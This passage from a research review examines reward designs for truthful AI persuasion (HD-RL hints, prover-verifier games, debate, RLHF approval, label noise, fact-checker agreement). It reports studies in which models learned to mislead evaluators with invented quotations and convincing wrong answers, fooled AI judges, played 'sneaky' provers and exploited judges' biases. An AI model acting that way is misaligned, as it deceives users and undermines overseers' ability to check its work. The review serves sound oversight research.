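| Simulated people | Correct decisions, as predicted from a language model's choices | 55.1% (50.9–59.2) | 61.8% (57.0–66.4) | 48.2% (43.3–53.1) |
| Own verdict | A correct verdict by the policy itself | 54.6% | 61.0% (55.8–65.9) | 48.1% (42.7–53.6) |
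| AI preference | Hints that a language model preferred | 51.0% (47.5–54.5) | 57.6% (53.5–61.7) | 44.3% (40.1–48.5) |

HD-RL beat every alternative by far more than chance would explain, including the own-verdict policy, whose overall interval the researchers show only in a chart. Most of the gain came on AI posts, where HD-RL was the only policy whose readers were right more than half the time.

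The test's four groups had 230, 136, 208 and 119 members, and random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce groups so uneven. Either the odds were unequal, which would be harmless, or more people left some groups than others before making a decision. In the second case, the readers who remained might differ between groups in ways that the adjustment doesn't correct.

The own-verdict policy wrote hints and then gave its own verdict on the post, earning +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. After training, 85.7% of its test verdicts were correct, but its readers did little better than chance. Its reward did not depend on how informative the hints were. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which researchers trained a model only on the correctness of its answers. On reading questions, the model's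 answers improved, but its explanations were often unconvincing, and human evaluators tended to mark them "unsure". On programming tasks, however, the evaluators became more confident and better calibrated, so rewarding correctness alone sometimes helps the reader.

For the AI-preference policy, Qwen 3.6 chose whichever of two sets of hints it judged more useful for detecting AI text in each post. Even when the post was AI-written, Qwen chose hints about typically human features 83.6% of the time. The original volunteers who read AI posts were right 65.3% of the time when the hints focused on AI-like features and 37.3% when they focused on human-like ones. The posts may have differed in other ways, but this gap may explain why training on Qwen's preferences left readers so poor at spotting AI text.

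### Real and simulated people

The simulated-people policy tests whether the volunteers were needed. It was trained in the same way as HD-RL, except that Qwen 3.6 made the 21,263 decisions. Qwen was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than the volunteers, and nearly always gave the same answer to the same post and hints, which made its decisions easier to learn. The simulator fitted to them had a log loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.13, compared with 0.50 for the simulator of real readers. But it modeled Qwen's decisions rather than people's, and the policy's hints left people 8.6 points less accurate than HD-RL's did.

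Shu and colleagues suspect that Qwen could already recognise AI text. If so, it could reach the right answer despite poor hints, and its decisions would be little guide to which hints help people who can't recognise AI text themselves. The comparison may also underrate simulation in general, because Qwen's instructions were to make a decision about each post, with no mention of answering as an ordinary reader would.

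Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* that even models given such instructions differ from people. They asked 391 people in the UK for their stances on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. Six language models then played each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality traits and starting stance. Five of the six showed no overall lean in either direction, but they changed their stances more often than people did and by smaller amounts. They also overused the neutral position. Without the real starting stances, all six failed to predict where people ended up, and the personality and demographic details made no consistent difference. A reward based on such simulated people could give credit to messages that would not change most real people's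 stances.

The choice of simulator can also change which persuader looks best. Moore compared ordinary language models playing the listener with a simulator that keeps a network of linked beliefs and updates their probabilities after each message. The ordinary models responded too readily to a naive persuader, and the two kinds of simulator ranked leading models' persuasiveness differently. On a 100-point scale of human likeness, the belief network scored 81, real people 80 and an ordinary model 65. A language model assigned these scores, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with people's actual decisions.

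Simulated users are too agreeable in other settings as well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulations volunteered more information, pushed back less when something went wrong and often gave the AI system higher ratings.

Fitting the simulator to real decisions avoids much, but not all, of this. HD-RL's simulator was trained on people's reactions to hints by GPT, Claude and Gemini, but it then scored hints from another model that was being trained to raise those scores. The more the policy changes, the less the original decisions help predict how people would respond. The final test shows that the simulator was still useful after three passes through the training posts. A longer run might need fresh human decisions along the way.

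### The missing comparison

Every reader in the final test saw hints, and so did the volunteers who scored 51.3% earlier. The experiment therefore shows that HD-RL's hints were better than three other sets of hints, but not that they were better than none. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the quantity that is missing:

> behavioural value = average decision score with the explanation − average decision score without it

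If readers would have scored 50% without hints, HD-RL's hints raised their scores by 13.7 points and the AI-preference hints raised them by one. If they would have scored 60%, HD-RL's hints added only 3.7 points, and the AI-preference hints lowered scores by nine. Two of the three researchers who defined this measure, Ziyang Guo and Jessica Hullman, also worked on HD-RL.

Most of the evidence favours the lower figure. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated content. Of the 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above chance. But practice can improve accuracy. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of texts and, without hints, chose which one they thought a human had written. Participants who learned the answer after each pair were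 right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Comparing two texts is easier than judging one alone, so the 65.1% can't simply serve as HD-RL's missing baseline. The study does show that feedback without explanation can produce gains of a similar size.

Hints might also work simply by making people read more carefully. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews and found that highlighting the words that mattered most to an AI model raised people's accuracy by 10 points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. A group that received random or generic hints would help separate this effect from the value of the information in HD-RL's hints.

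The average may also hide large differences between readers. According to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), people who often write with language models can recognise AI articles very accurately without any training, while other people perform at about chance. Shu and colleagues collected no demographic information, so their 63.7% could combine a large benefit for novices with little or none for experienced users.

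### What each measure of belief misses

The formulas for position-directed and truth-directed rewards use a person's confidence, but HD-RL records only a choice, so its reward depends on the predicted share of people who choose correctly. The same message can score well on one of these three measures and badly on another.

Stated confidence picks up small changes in belief. Moore asked people to rate a claim from 0 to 100 after every message. About half barely changed their ratings, while the rest moved a good deal early on and then drifted part of the way back. A single choice at the end would not show this. But people may not mean the number they give. Paying them according to a *proper scoring rule*, under which they expect to earn the most by reporting their true probability, can encourage honesty.

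In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) built a training reward from such a rule. Their model wrote a paragraph that could include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A simulated reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. When the open model Llama 2 7B was trained this way, its readers were better calibrated than readers of versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

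HD-RL uses almost the same formula, but applies the logarithm to the share of readers who choose correctly instead of one reader's probability. Suppose readers always choose the answer they think more likely. If hints raise everyone's confidence in the correct answer from 45% to 55%, the share choosing correctly rises from zero to 100%, but a further increase in confidence to 95% doesn't change that share. Choices are still worth measuring, because people often have to act on one answer. But a wrong choice made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with near certainty. Milička and colleagues found that people without feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident, which their choices alone would not have revealed.

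The share of correct choices also doesn't show who changed their mind. Suppose 50 of 100 readers would be right without hints and 64 are right with them. The hints might have corrected 14 people and misled nobody, or they might have corrected 40 and misled 26. HD-RL can't distinguish these cases, because each reader judges a post only once, with the hints already on screen. Knowing which case holds wouldn't change which hints earn the most reward, just as subtracting the "before" term wouldn't, but it would show whether the system harms some of the people it advises.

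### A checker that learns to resist

HD-RL's simulator stays fixed while the policy learns to influence it. Prover-verifier games, an older way of rewarding answers that are both convincing and correct, also train the checker. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one developed at OpenAI for grade-school maths problems with known answers. The team had found that rewarding a model only for correct answers eventually made its solutions almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as that training went on.

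In the game, a large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to convince the new verifier. Its instructions tell it to be either "helpful", and convince the verifier of a correct answer, or "sneaky", and convince it of a wrong one.

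In the version that worked best, a solution that scores below the average for its problem gets a reward of −1. For a solution that scores above the average, the size of the reward is the margin above the average. The reward is positive if the answer suits the prover's role (correct for a helpful prover, incorrect for a sneaky one) and negative if it doesn't. More convincing mistakes therefore bring a helpful prover a larger penalty. Training on the sneaky solutions helps the verifier learn to spot subtle errors.

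Over successive rounds, people checking the helpful prover's solutions became faster and more accurate, even though only a model had checked them during training. The training probably carried over to people because the small verifier, like hurried people, could not easily solve the problems alone. Qwen, which stood in for HD-RL's readers, did not have this weakness. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, a verifier as large as the prover failed to become more robust from round to round, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable.

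The readable solutions were correct less often, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss by dividing the work. They first trained a solver to be correct, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions to be easy to check without changing the answers. The translator's versions were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while a prover trained in the older way reached 22.3%. When the solver was wrong, the translator lost reward for being convincing, so training favored leaving the mistake visible. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

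People are also less dependable checkers than the theory behind these games assumes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people can misjudge a claim even when they know which check to perform. In the theory, a checking procedure is *sound* if no prover can get a false claim accepted. A checker that resists the sneaky provers in an experiment may still not be sound, because a better prover might succeed. Nobody has run even this limited test on HD-RL, which would require training a policy to write hints that make its readers choose wrongly.

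### Rewarding what the reader doesn't already have

An accurate hint is useless if it repeats what the reader already knows. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to avoid this. The reader has a recommendation, such as an AI system's estimate that a patient has a heart problem, and a longer text, such as a radiologist's report. The model picks out findings from the text and earns a reward if adding them to the recommendation makes the best possible decision better than it would be with the recommendation alone.

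Suppose the recommendation gives a group of patients a 70% chance of having the condition. Someone who always answers "yes" will be right 70% of the time. Now suppose half of the reports mention fluid around the lungs, and that 95% of those patients have the condition, compared with 45% of the others. Answering "yes" for the first half and "no" for the second is right 75% of the time:

> 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.75

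The finding is worth 0.05. If the two rates were 90% and 50%, it would be worth nothing, because the best answer for every patient would still be right 70% of the time on average. Like HD-RL's count of correct choices, this version of the reward isn't affected by changes in confidence that don't change a decision.

In training, the model gets up to one point, depending on how much of the available improvement its findings provide. It gets nothing if the program detects that any finding is absent from the text, which discourages inventing evidence. It gets the full point for listing no findings when none would be useful. The reward is calculated without real people and assumes an ideal reader who knows how each finding relates to the truth.

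Guo and colleagues then tested the findings on 232 people, this time including the comparison that HD-RL lacks. Participants judged whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic, using a recommendation based on one demographic group's ratings. They were right 49.8% of the time (95% interval 46.0–53.9) with the recommendation alone and 60.9% (56.7–65.1) when they also had ComplLLM's findings.

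When participants instead saw direct predictions from a model trained for the task, they were right only 48.2% of the time (43.8–52.3). In theory these predictions were the most useful help available, since an ideal reader would have followed them. The participants evidently didn't follow them, or didn't do so at the right moments. A reward based on an ideal reader can therefore overrate help that real people don't use. HD-RL tries to solve this problem by learning from people's actual decisions.

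In this experiment, the correct answer was whatever most annotators had said about a conversation. Participants who improved had become better at matching the majority's opinion, which may be the only truth label available for a question like toxicity.

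## Where the truth labels come from and what wrong ones do

A majority vote is one of the weaker grounds for a truth label. Developers can choose stronger ones, but Evans and colleagues point out that nobody has full knowledge of what is true, so every procedure for deciding it will sometimes be wrong. The effect on training depends on how often the labels are wrong and whether the policy can identify the wrong ones.

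### Six sources of labels

| Source | Example | Delay | Typical error | Questions it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known by construction | Whether a person or an AI wrote one of HD-RL's posts | None | An item in the wrong category, such as a "human" post copied from a bot | Anything the researchers didn't make or collect themselves |
| Proof or computation | The answer to a maths problem, or whether a program passes its tests | Often seconds | A mistaken answer key, or tests that miss a fault | Questions nobody can state precisely enough |
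| Resolved forecast | Whether a candidate wins an election | Days to years | Unclear wording about what counts as the event happening | Causes, and what would have happened otherwise |
| Measurement | The surface temperature of Venus | Minutes to decades | A faulty instrument or an unrepresentative sample | Anything nobody has found a way to measure |
| Expert consensus | Whether smoking causes lung cancer | Often decades | A mistake shared by the whole field | New questions, and those on which experts disagree |
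| Fact-checkers' rating | Whether a politician quoted a crime figure correctly | Minutes for an AI, days for a person | A misreading of the claim, or reliance on poor sources | Claims with little public evidence either way |

Labels known by construction can also come from fiction. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used short detective stories that came with a solution. The solution stays correct even if most readers suspect someone else, which is an advantage over a majority vote, but it is true only within the story.

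Computed labels can be wrong in less obvious ways. In APPS, a collection of programming problems, there are 34 tests per problem on average, and a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. If a program has a bug that none of the tests triggers, it is wrongly labelled correct. Maths training often checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning also counts as correct.

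With forecasts, a reward based on accurate labels can still penalise good advice. If the evidence supports a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, a system that left its listener at 70% scores badly. If the reward favours calibration, these penalties average out, but only over many forecasts.

Some labels that look like expert verdicts are based on agreement among readers. Many AI experiments take their known answers from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Three to five people, reading without a time limit, decided which choice was correct.

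### When labels are wrong at random

Suppose a question has two possible answers and its label is wrong with probability e, regardless of what the question is about. Let q be the listener's final confidence in the true answer. As before, we can leave out the starting confidence. When the label is right, the linear reward is q. When it is wrong, the reward is the listener's confidence in the false answer, 1 − q. The expected reward is:

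> (1 − e)q + e(1 − q) = e + (1 − 2e)q

Suppose each question has two possible answers, a random fraction e of the labels are wrong, and the reward is the person's confidence in the answer labelled true. If q is their confidence in the answer that is actually true, the average reward is e + (1 − 2e)q, which rises with q as long as e is below one half. If one label in ten is wrong, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.8q, so moving someone from 30% to 60% confidence in the truth adds 0.24 instead of 0.30. Random errors below one half therefore shrink the differences in reward between messages without changing which message scores highest, and more training questions can make up for the loss. At e = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above that, moving people toward the false answer raises the average reward.

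As with uncertain evidence, the linear reward trains the policy to make listeners certain. This is harmless if the policy can establish the truth independently of the labels. But if it relies only on what it learned from the labels, listeners end up overconfident, because one in ten of those labels is wrong.

The expected logarithmic reward is:

> (1 − e) log q + e log(1 − q)

If e is the share of labels that are wrong and q is the listener's confidence, the expected reward is highest where (1 − e)/q = e/(1 − q), which gives q = 1 − e. With one label in ten wrong, the expected reward is highest when the listener ends up 90% confident.

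| Final confidence in the true answer | Linear: 0.1 + 0.8q | Logarithmic: 0.9 log q + 0.1 log(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.66 | −0.44 |
| 90% | 0.82 | −0.33 |
| 99% | 0.89 | −0.47 |
| 99.9% | 0.90 | −0.69 |

Under the logarithmic reward, leaving someone 99.9% sure of the truth scores about the same as leaving them undecided, because the occasional wrong label brings such a large penalty. As a result, people end up doubting things the policy may be able to show beyond doubt. A developer who knows the label error rate e can correct for this by rewarding the logarithm of (1 − e)b + e(1 − b) instead of log b, where b is the listener's confidence in the labelled answer. Certainty in the truth then scores best again, but developers rarely know e well.

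### When the policy can predict the mistakes

These results assume that nothing about a question predicts whether its label is wrong. But real errors tend to cluster, because the same rule, source or prejudice produces many of them.

Suppose again that a tenth of the labels are wrong, but this time they are all the labels in one recognisable category. A policy that leads everyone to the truth earns the full linear reward on nine questions in ten and nothing on the rest, for an average of 0.9. A policy that misleads people within that category and leads them to the truth elsewhere earns 1.0. Training now favours a policy that learns the errors and passes them on, even though the overall error rate hasn't changed.

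The logarithmic reward strengthens the incentive to learn the errors. Under HD-RL's version, which can't fall below −5, the truthful policy averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, while the policy that repeats the errors averages 1.0. Learning the errors therefore raises the average reward by 0.6 instead of 0.1.

The comparison changes when only some of a category's labels are wrong and the policy can't distinguish them from the correct ones. If 30% are wrong, the linear reward still pushes people to certainty in the truth, while the logarithmic reward leaves them 70% confident in it. If 60% are wrong, the linear reward pushes them to certainty in the falsehood, and the logarithmic reward leaves them 40% confident in the truth.

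Conspiracy theories could easily become such a category if a developer saved effort by labelling them all false. Costello and colleagues' fact-check rated 91% of their participants' theories false and 2% true, so the shortcut would seldom be clearly wrong, and an audit of 50 labels might find one mistake. But it would mislabel every true theory. Watergate was a real conspiracy, yet if a system lowered someone's confidence in it from 60% to 10%, their confidence in the recorded answer, "false", would rise from 40% to 90%, and the system would earn +0.50. The logarithmic reward would not encourage caution here either, because every label in the category is the same.

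The number of true theories also depends on the rating method. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues that reduce conspiracy beliefs, also used an AI model with web search, but told it to judge each belief's central conspiratorial implication instead of its background. In its two experiments, the model rated 70% and 73% of beliefs false or mostly false, 19% and 15% mixed, and 7.5% and 10.4% plausible or mostly true. The two teams studied different people and used different scales, so their ratings could both be right. Still, a blanket label seems safe under one team's ratings and much riskier under the other's.

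Labelling claims by category is most tempting while events are still unfolding and there is little evidence to check the claims against. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) used GPT-4o to sort participants' written responses into conspiratorial, possibly conspiratorial and not conspiratorial. This was reasonable because the categories were used only to decide whose results to analyse. They would be unsafe as truth labels, because knowing what kind of claim a person is making doesn't show whether the claim is true.

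Training a model on wrong labels may also harm its answers to unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.6, the model HD-RL started from, to imitate wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. They then asked it unrelated questions and counted *misaligned* replies, such as those expressing harmful aims. The share was 4% after training on mildly wrong maths answers and over 60% after training on the most absurd ones. The trained model gave wrong answers to open-ended questions, but in multiple-choice questions it still assigned higher probabilities to the right answers.

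A second experiment trained the model on false versions of 12 news events, one at a time. The more strongly it still represented the true version afterwards, the more misaligned it became. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of each false data set, so a developer screening for harmful content would probably have accepted them. The model was trained to imitate data that was false throughout, and a reward with a few scattered errors may not have the same effect. The risk seems greatest when a whole category is mislabelled, because the policy would have to argue repeatedly for answers it represents as false.

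### Questions that nobody can check

Even perfect labels cover only checkable questions, but users also ask about things like why a marriage failed or what a new technology will do to their profession. This creates a selection problem, because the questions trainers can check differ from the rest in ways that affect persuasion. For example, checkable questions usually have decisive evidence, so a policy may learn that confident arguments earn more reward. If it argued as confidently when the evidence was mixed, it would leave people too sure.

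Training also can't distinguish two policies that behave identically on the labelled questions, because both earn the same reward. One might lead people to the truth on every subject, while the other does so only where an answer looks checkable and tells people what they like to hear elsewhere.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, describes a similar case on a small scale. Their programming reward gave full marks to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. After training, one incorrect program passed every test that a human evaluator wrote for it, but only 26.8% of the full set. It failed harder tests that the training reward didn't cover and the evaluator hadn't thought of.

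There is little direct evidence on whether truth-directed training transfers. HD-RL's final test used new posts of the same kind as those in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared a model rewarded for correct maths answers with models rewarded for convincing an AI judge. Rewarding correct answers gave the best accuracy on new problems, but also a larger gap between the reward on training problems and the reward on new ones. All the problems were of the same competition type, so these results provide little evidence about other subjects.

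Correcting one belief may also improve a listener's other beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people read an AI debate about one aspect of an unfamiliar technology and then answer a question about another. For example, someone who learned from a debate on 1970s policy that supersonic airliners had existed should find it easier to answer a question about a supersonic crash in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as transfer, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

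None of these experiments tested whether training on one kind of label transfers to another. A developer could test this by, for example, training on measurements and testing on forecasts that resolve later.

### Rewarding approval instead

When truth labels are missing, a developer can ask evaluators whether an answer seems right and reward the policy for their approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard part of chatbot training, works much like this. People rate or compare answers, a reward model is trained to predict their judgments, and the policy is then trained to produce answers with high predicted approval.

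Let a be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that evaluators accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then:

> approval rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f

A policy earns the same reward whether it raises its approval by being right more often, which increases a, or by making its mistakes more convincing, which increases f.

Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training mostly increased f. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program.

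| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model based on ratings for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers became barely more accurate. The trained reading model invented quotations and statistics, and evaluators found its inventions more convincing than the untrained model's. In the runs described earlier, where the researchers rewarded only correct answers, acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning in general.

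The reading results are now in serious doubt. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* examined the original code and found that the reward models never saw the stories, so they could score arguments only on whether they sounded good. The policy saw stories cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and it learned to give the same answer letter nearly every time. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training on approval raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the two reading rewards and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. On programming, they found about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut short but did not rerun the training.

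The repaired experiment shows that approval can work well when the evaluator has the evidence needed to check an answer. The original experiment gave its reward models no such evidence, apparently by mistake, but evaluators often lack it too on questions for which developers have no labels. Even then, misleading arguments aren't inevitable. When the critics withheld the stories again but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed near chance, and the approval score did not rise at the expense of accuracy.

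Later experiments have mostly used AI judges, which are cheaper than people. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen models on school maths problems, using the models' own verdicts on their answers as the reward. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A control run that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy by three points without inflating the acceptance rate. Adding judges from other model families didn't solve the problem. A panel of three judges that all had to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, because all three missed the same errors.

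Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the models from reasoning at length. When a model could reason and was right about 84% of the time, the gap between approval and accuracy was only about nine points. Approval is therefore least reliable on the questions a policy tends to get wrong. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. But this works only if the judge can usually solve the problem, and then its own answer could have served as the label.

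In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), rewarding correct answers raised the accuracy of one model's most likely answers by 5.4 points, while rewarding a judge's approval did not clearly raise it. Late in one run, a judge accepted 97% of wrong answers that broke off partway. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied tasks without checkable answers. With enough training on a judge's approval, the small Llama 3.1 8B learned writing patterns that also fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

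### Debate before a judge

A debate between two models is meant to help a judge who couldn't settle the question alone. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, training uses no truth labels. It rewards the side that wins, and if the winner's reward is r, the loser's is 1 − r.

In a debate over whether Venus is hotter than Mercury, the debater arguing for Mercury can truthfully say that it gets more sunlight. The opponent, who gains by exposing the gap in this argument, replies that the atmosphere of Venus traps heat. The judge may be unable to calculate a planet's temperature but can look up whether Venus has a thick carbon dioxide atmosphere. According to *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, the main motivation for debate is that two strong systems can break a hard dispute down into claims a weaker judge can evaluate.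 If true answers survive this scrutiny better, a system that is allowed to choose its side will do best by choosing the true one.

A system might also choose a side by guessing what the judge wants to hear. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments on moral dilemmas and contested opinions, models given a description of the judge tended to pick the side the judge would favour rather than the one they had taken themselves.

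The most encouraging recent result comes from human judges. In the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose topics that few people know much about and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who instead questioned a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer. The debate group started lower, and guessing again would move its accuracy toward 50%, so part of the gain may not be due to the debates.

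A judge's verdicts can serve as truth labels, and at 57.6% accuracy their error rate, e, is about 0.42. If the errors were random, the linear reward would keep only 15% of its strength (1 − 2 × 0.424), and the logarithmic reward would leave people 58% confident in the truth. Combining several judges by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. At 65.3%, the linear reward would keep about 31% of its strength, twice as much as at 57.6%.

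The errors are unlikely to be random, though, because debaters can learn what sways a judge. Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about the detective stories. In some debates, one side tried to exploit judges' biases with a style such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These styles moved verdicts 8.6 points toward the side using them (95% interval 2.9–14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The experiment was too small to confirm the effect of any single style. The researchers used only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average attempt might have a smaller effect.

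AI judges benefit less consistently. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker judge decided whether to accept it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead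 of checking them. Five pairings are too few to show that this pattern holds generally, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether it would hold where no program can check the answer.

The best evidence that debate works as a training reward comes from Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini model on competition maths, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

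| Reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's approval of the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critic's reply | 74.7% |
| Correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between approval and true labels. It also kept accuracy near its peak, whereas under approval alone it fell as the policy learned to fool the judge. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without labels can't tell when to stop training. But debate worked only with a word limit on the critic. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won nearly every time, even against correct solutions.

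The experiment in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* had a similar problem. The proposed solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack everything harshly, sometimes after first agreeing with the solution, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct answers. Someone who wants only better solutions could perhaps tolerate the judge's errors, but its verdicts would make poor truth labels. The researchers present only one run of each set-up.

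Designers of debate methods also distinguish random mistakes from predictable ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a method that assumes the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions and that nobody knows which ones. One debater argues that a statement is true, and the other may tamper with some of the judge's answers while trying to refute it. A case that survives this can't depend on a few mistaken judgments, but errors in known places need other remedies.

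One remedy is a jury, but Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries help only when the jurors' errors are fairly independent, and that a shared bias can make the group worse than its members. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments fit this. In panels of similar judges, minorities that started out right gave up their answer more often than minorities that started out wrong corrected theirs, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In mixed panels, the opposite happened.

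## Who decides what counts as true

A fact-checker's wrong verdict usually does limited damage, because it appears in an article that people can examine, dispute or ignore. It has far more influence if a developer uses it as a truth label to train a persuasive AI. The AI then learns whatever arguments best move people toward that verdict, including arguments the fact-checker never made and wouldn't accept.

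A single mistake can also reach many people. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users asked about a mislabelled claim, 70,000 people a week would get a practised argument for the wrong answer. Someone who asks several human advisers may notice a conflict because they make different mistakes, but every copy of a model makes the same mistake. Users see the model's argument but not the verdict behind it. If the certifier later corrects the verdict, the model keeps arguing for the old one until its developer retrains it or otherwise intervenes.

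### How often certifiers agree

Measuring a certifier's accuracy requires a better certifier to compare it with, so most studies measure agreement instead. Two certifiers may agree because they share an error, but if they contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

Professional fact-checkers rarely contradict each other in print. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) compared 749 claims that two US fact-checkers, PolitiFact and Snopes, had both rated. The two rated 228 differently, but only one real conflict remained after the researchers adjusted for minor differences between the ratings. The encyclopedia article *Fact checking* describes Chloe Lim's similar comparison of PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*. Of 77 statements both had checked, 49 received the same rating and 22 received close ones. At another US organisation, FactCheck.org, four people usually review each item, including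 two editors and a fact-checker, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025).

These organisations chose which claims to check, and agreement seems to be much lower on the posts that ordinary users see. *@Grok Is This True?* examined 1,671,841 fact-check requests that users of the social network X sent to two AI systems, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that the study also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, and Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. If every verdict were simply "true" or "false", and the three made independent mistakes equally often, 59.3% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 28% of the time. The error rate would be lower if some disagreements were only about degree.

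On this measure, an AI system does about as well as a professional working alone, though neither does well. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a larger test, in which 15 language models tried to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims on a six-point scale. The models struggled but did better with curated evidence, so an AI certifier's verdicts depend partly on whoever selects its evidence.

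AI systems may agree with each other more than people do. Wack and Warren had Perplexity check a sample of Grok's verdicts. When Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones. The professionals had rated different posts, though, and two models may agree because they were trained on much of the same text. Zhou's panels of AI judges showed that adding more models doesn't help much when they all miss the same errors.

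Crowds can also act as certifiers. On X, users can write Community Notes, which add context to a post. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, X displays a note only if users who have disagreed about other notes agree that this one is helpful. This rule makes it harder for one political camp to control the result. In *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023), the majority verdict of note writers matched that of users citing professional fact-checks on 80.2% of the posts that both groups covered. This figure is about note writers, so it doesn't show how accurate the displayed notes are.

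Few proposed Community Notes are displayed on X. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Grok usually answers within seconds, but 84.4% of these posts had received no note at all, and only 3.3% had a note on display.

### Verdicts that are mostly "false"

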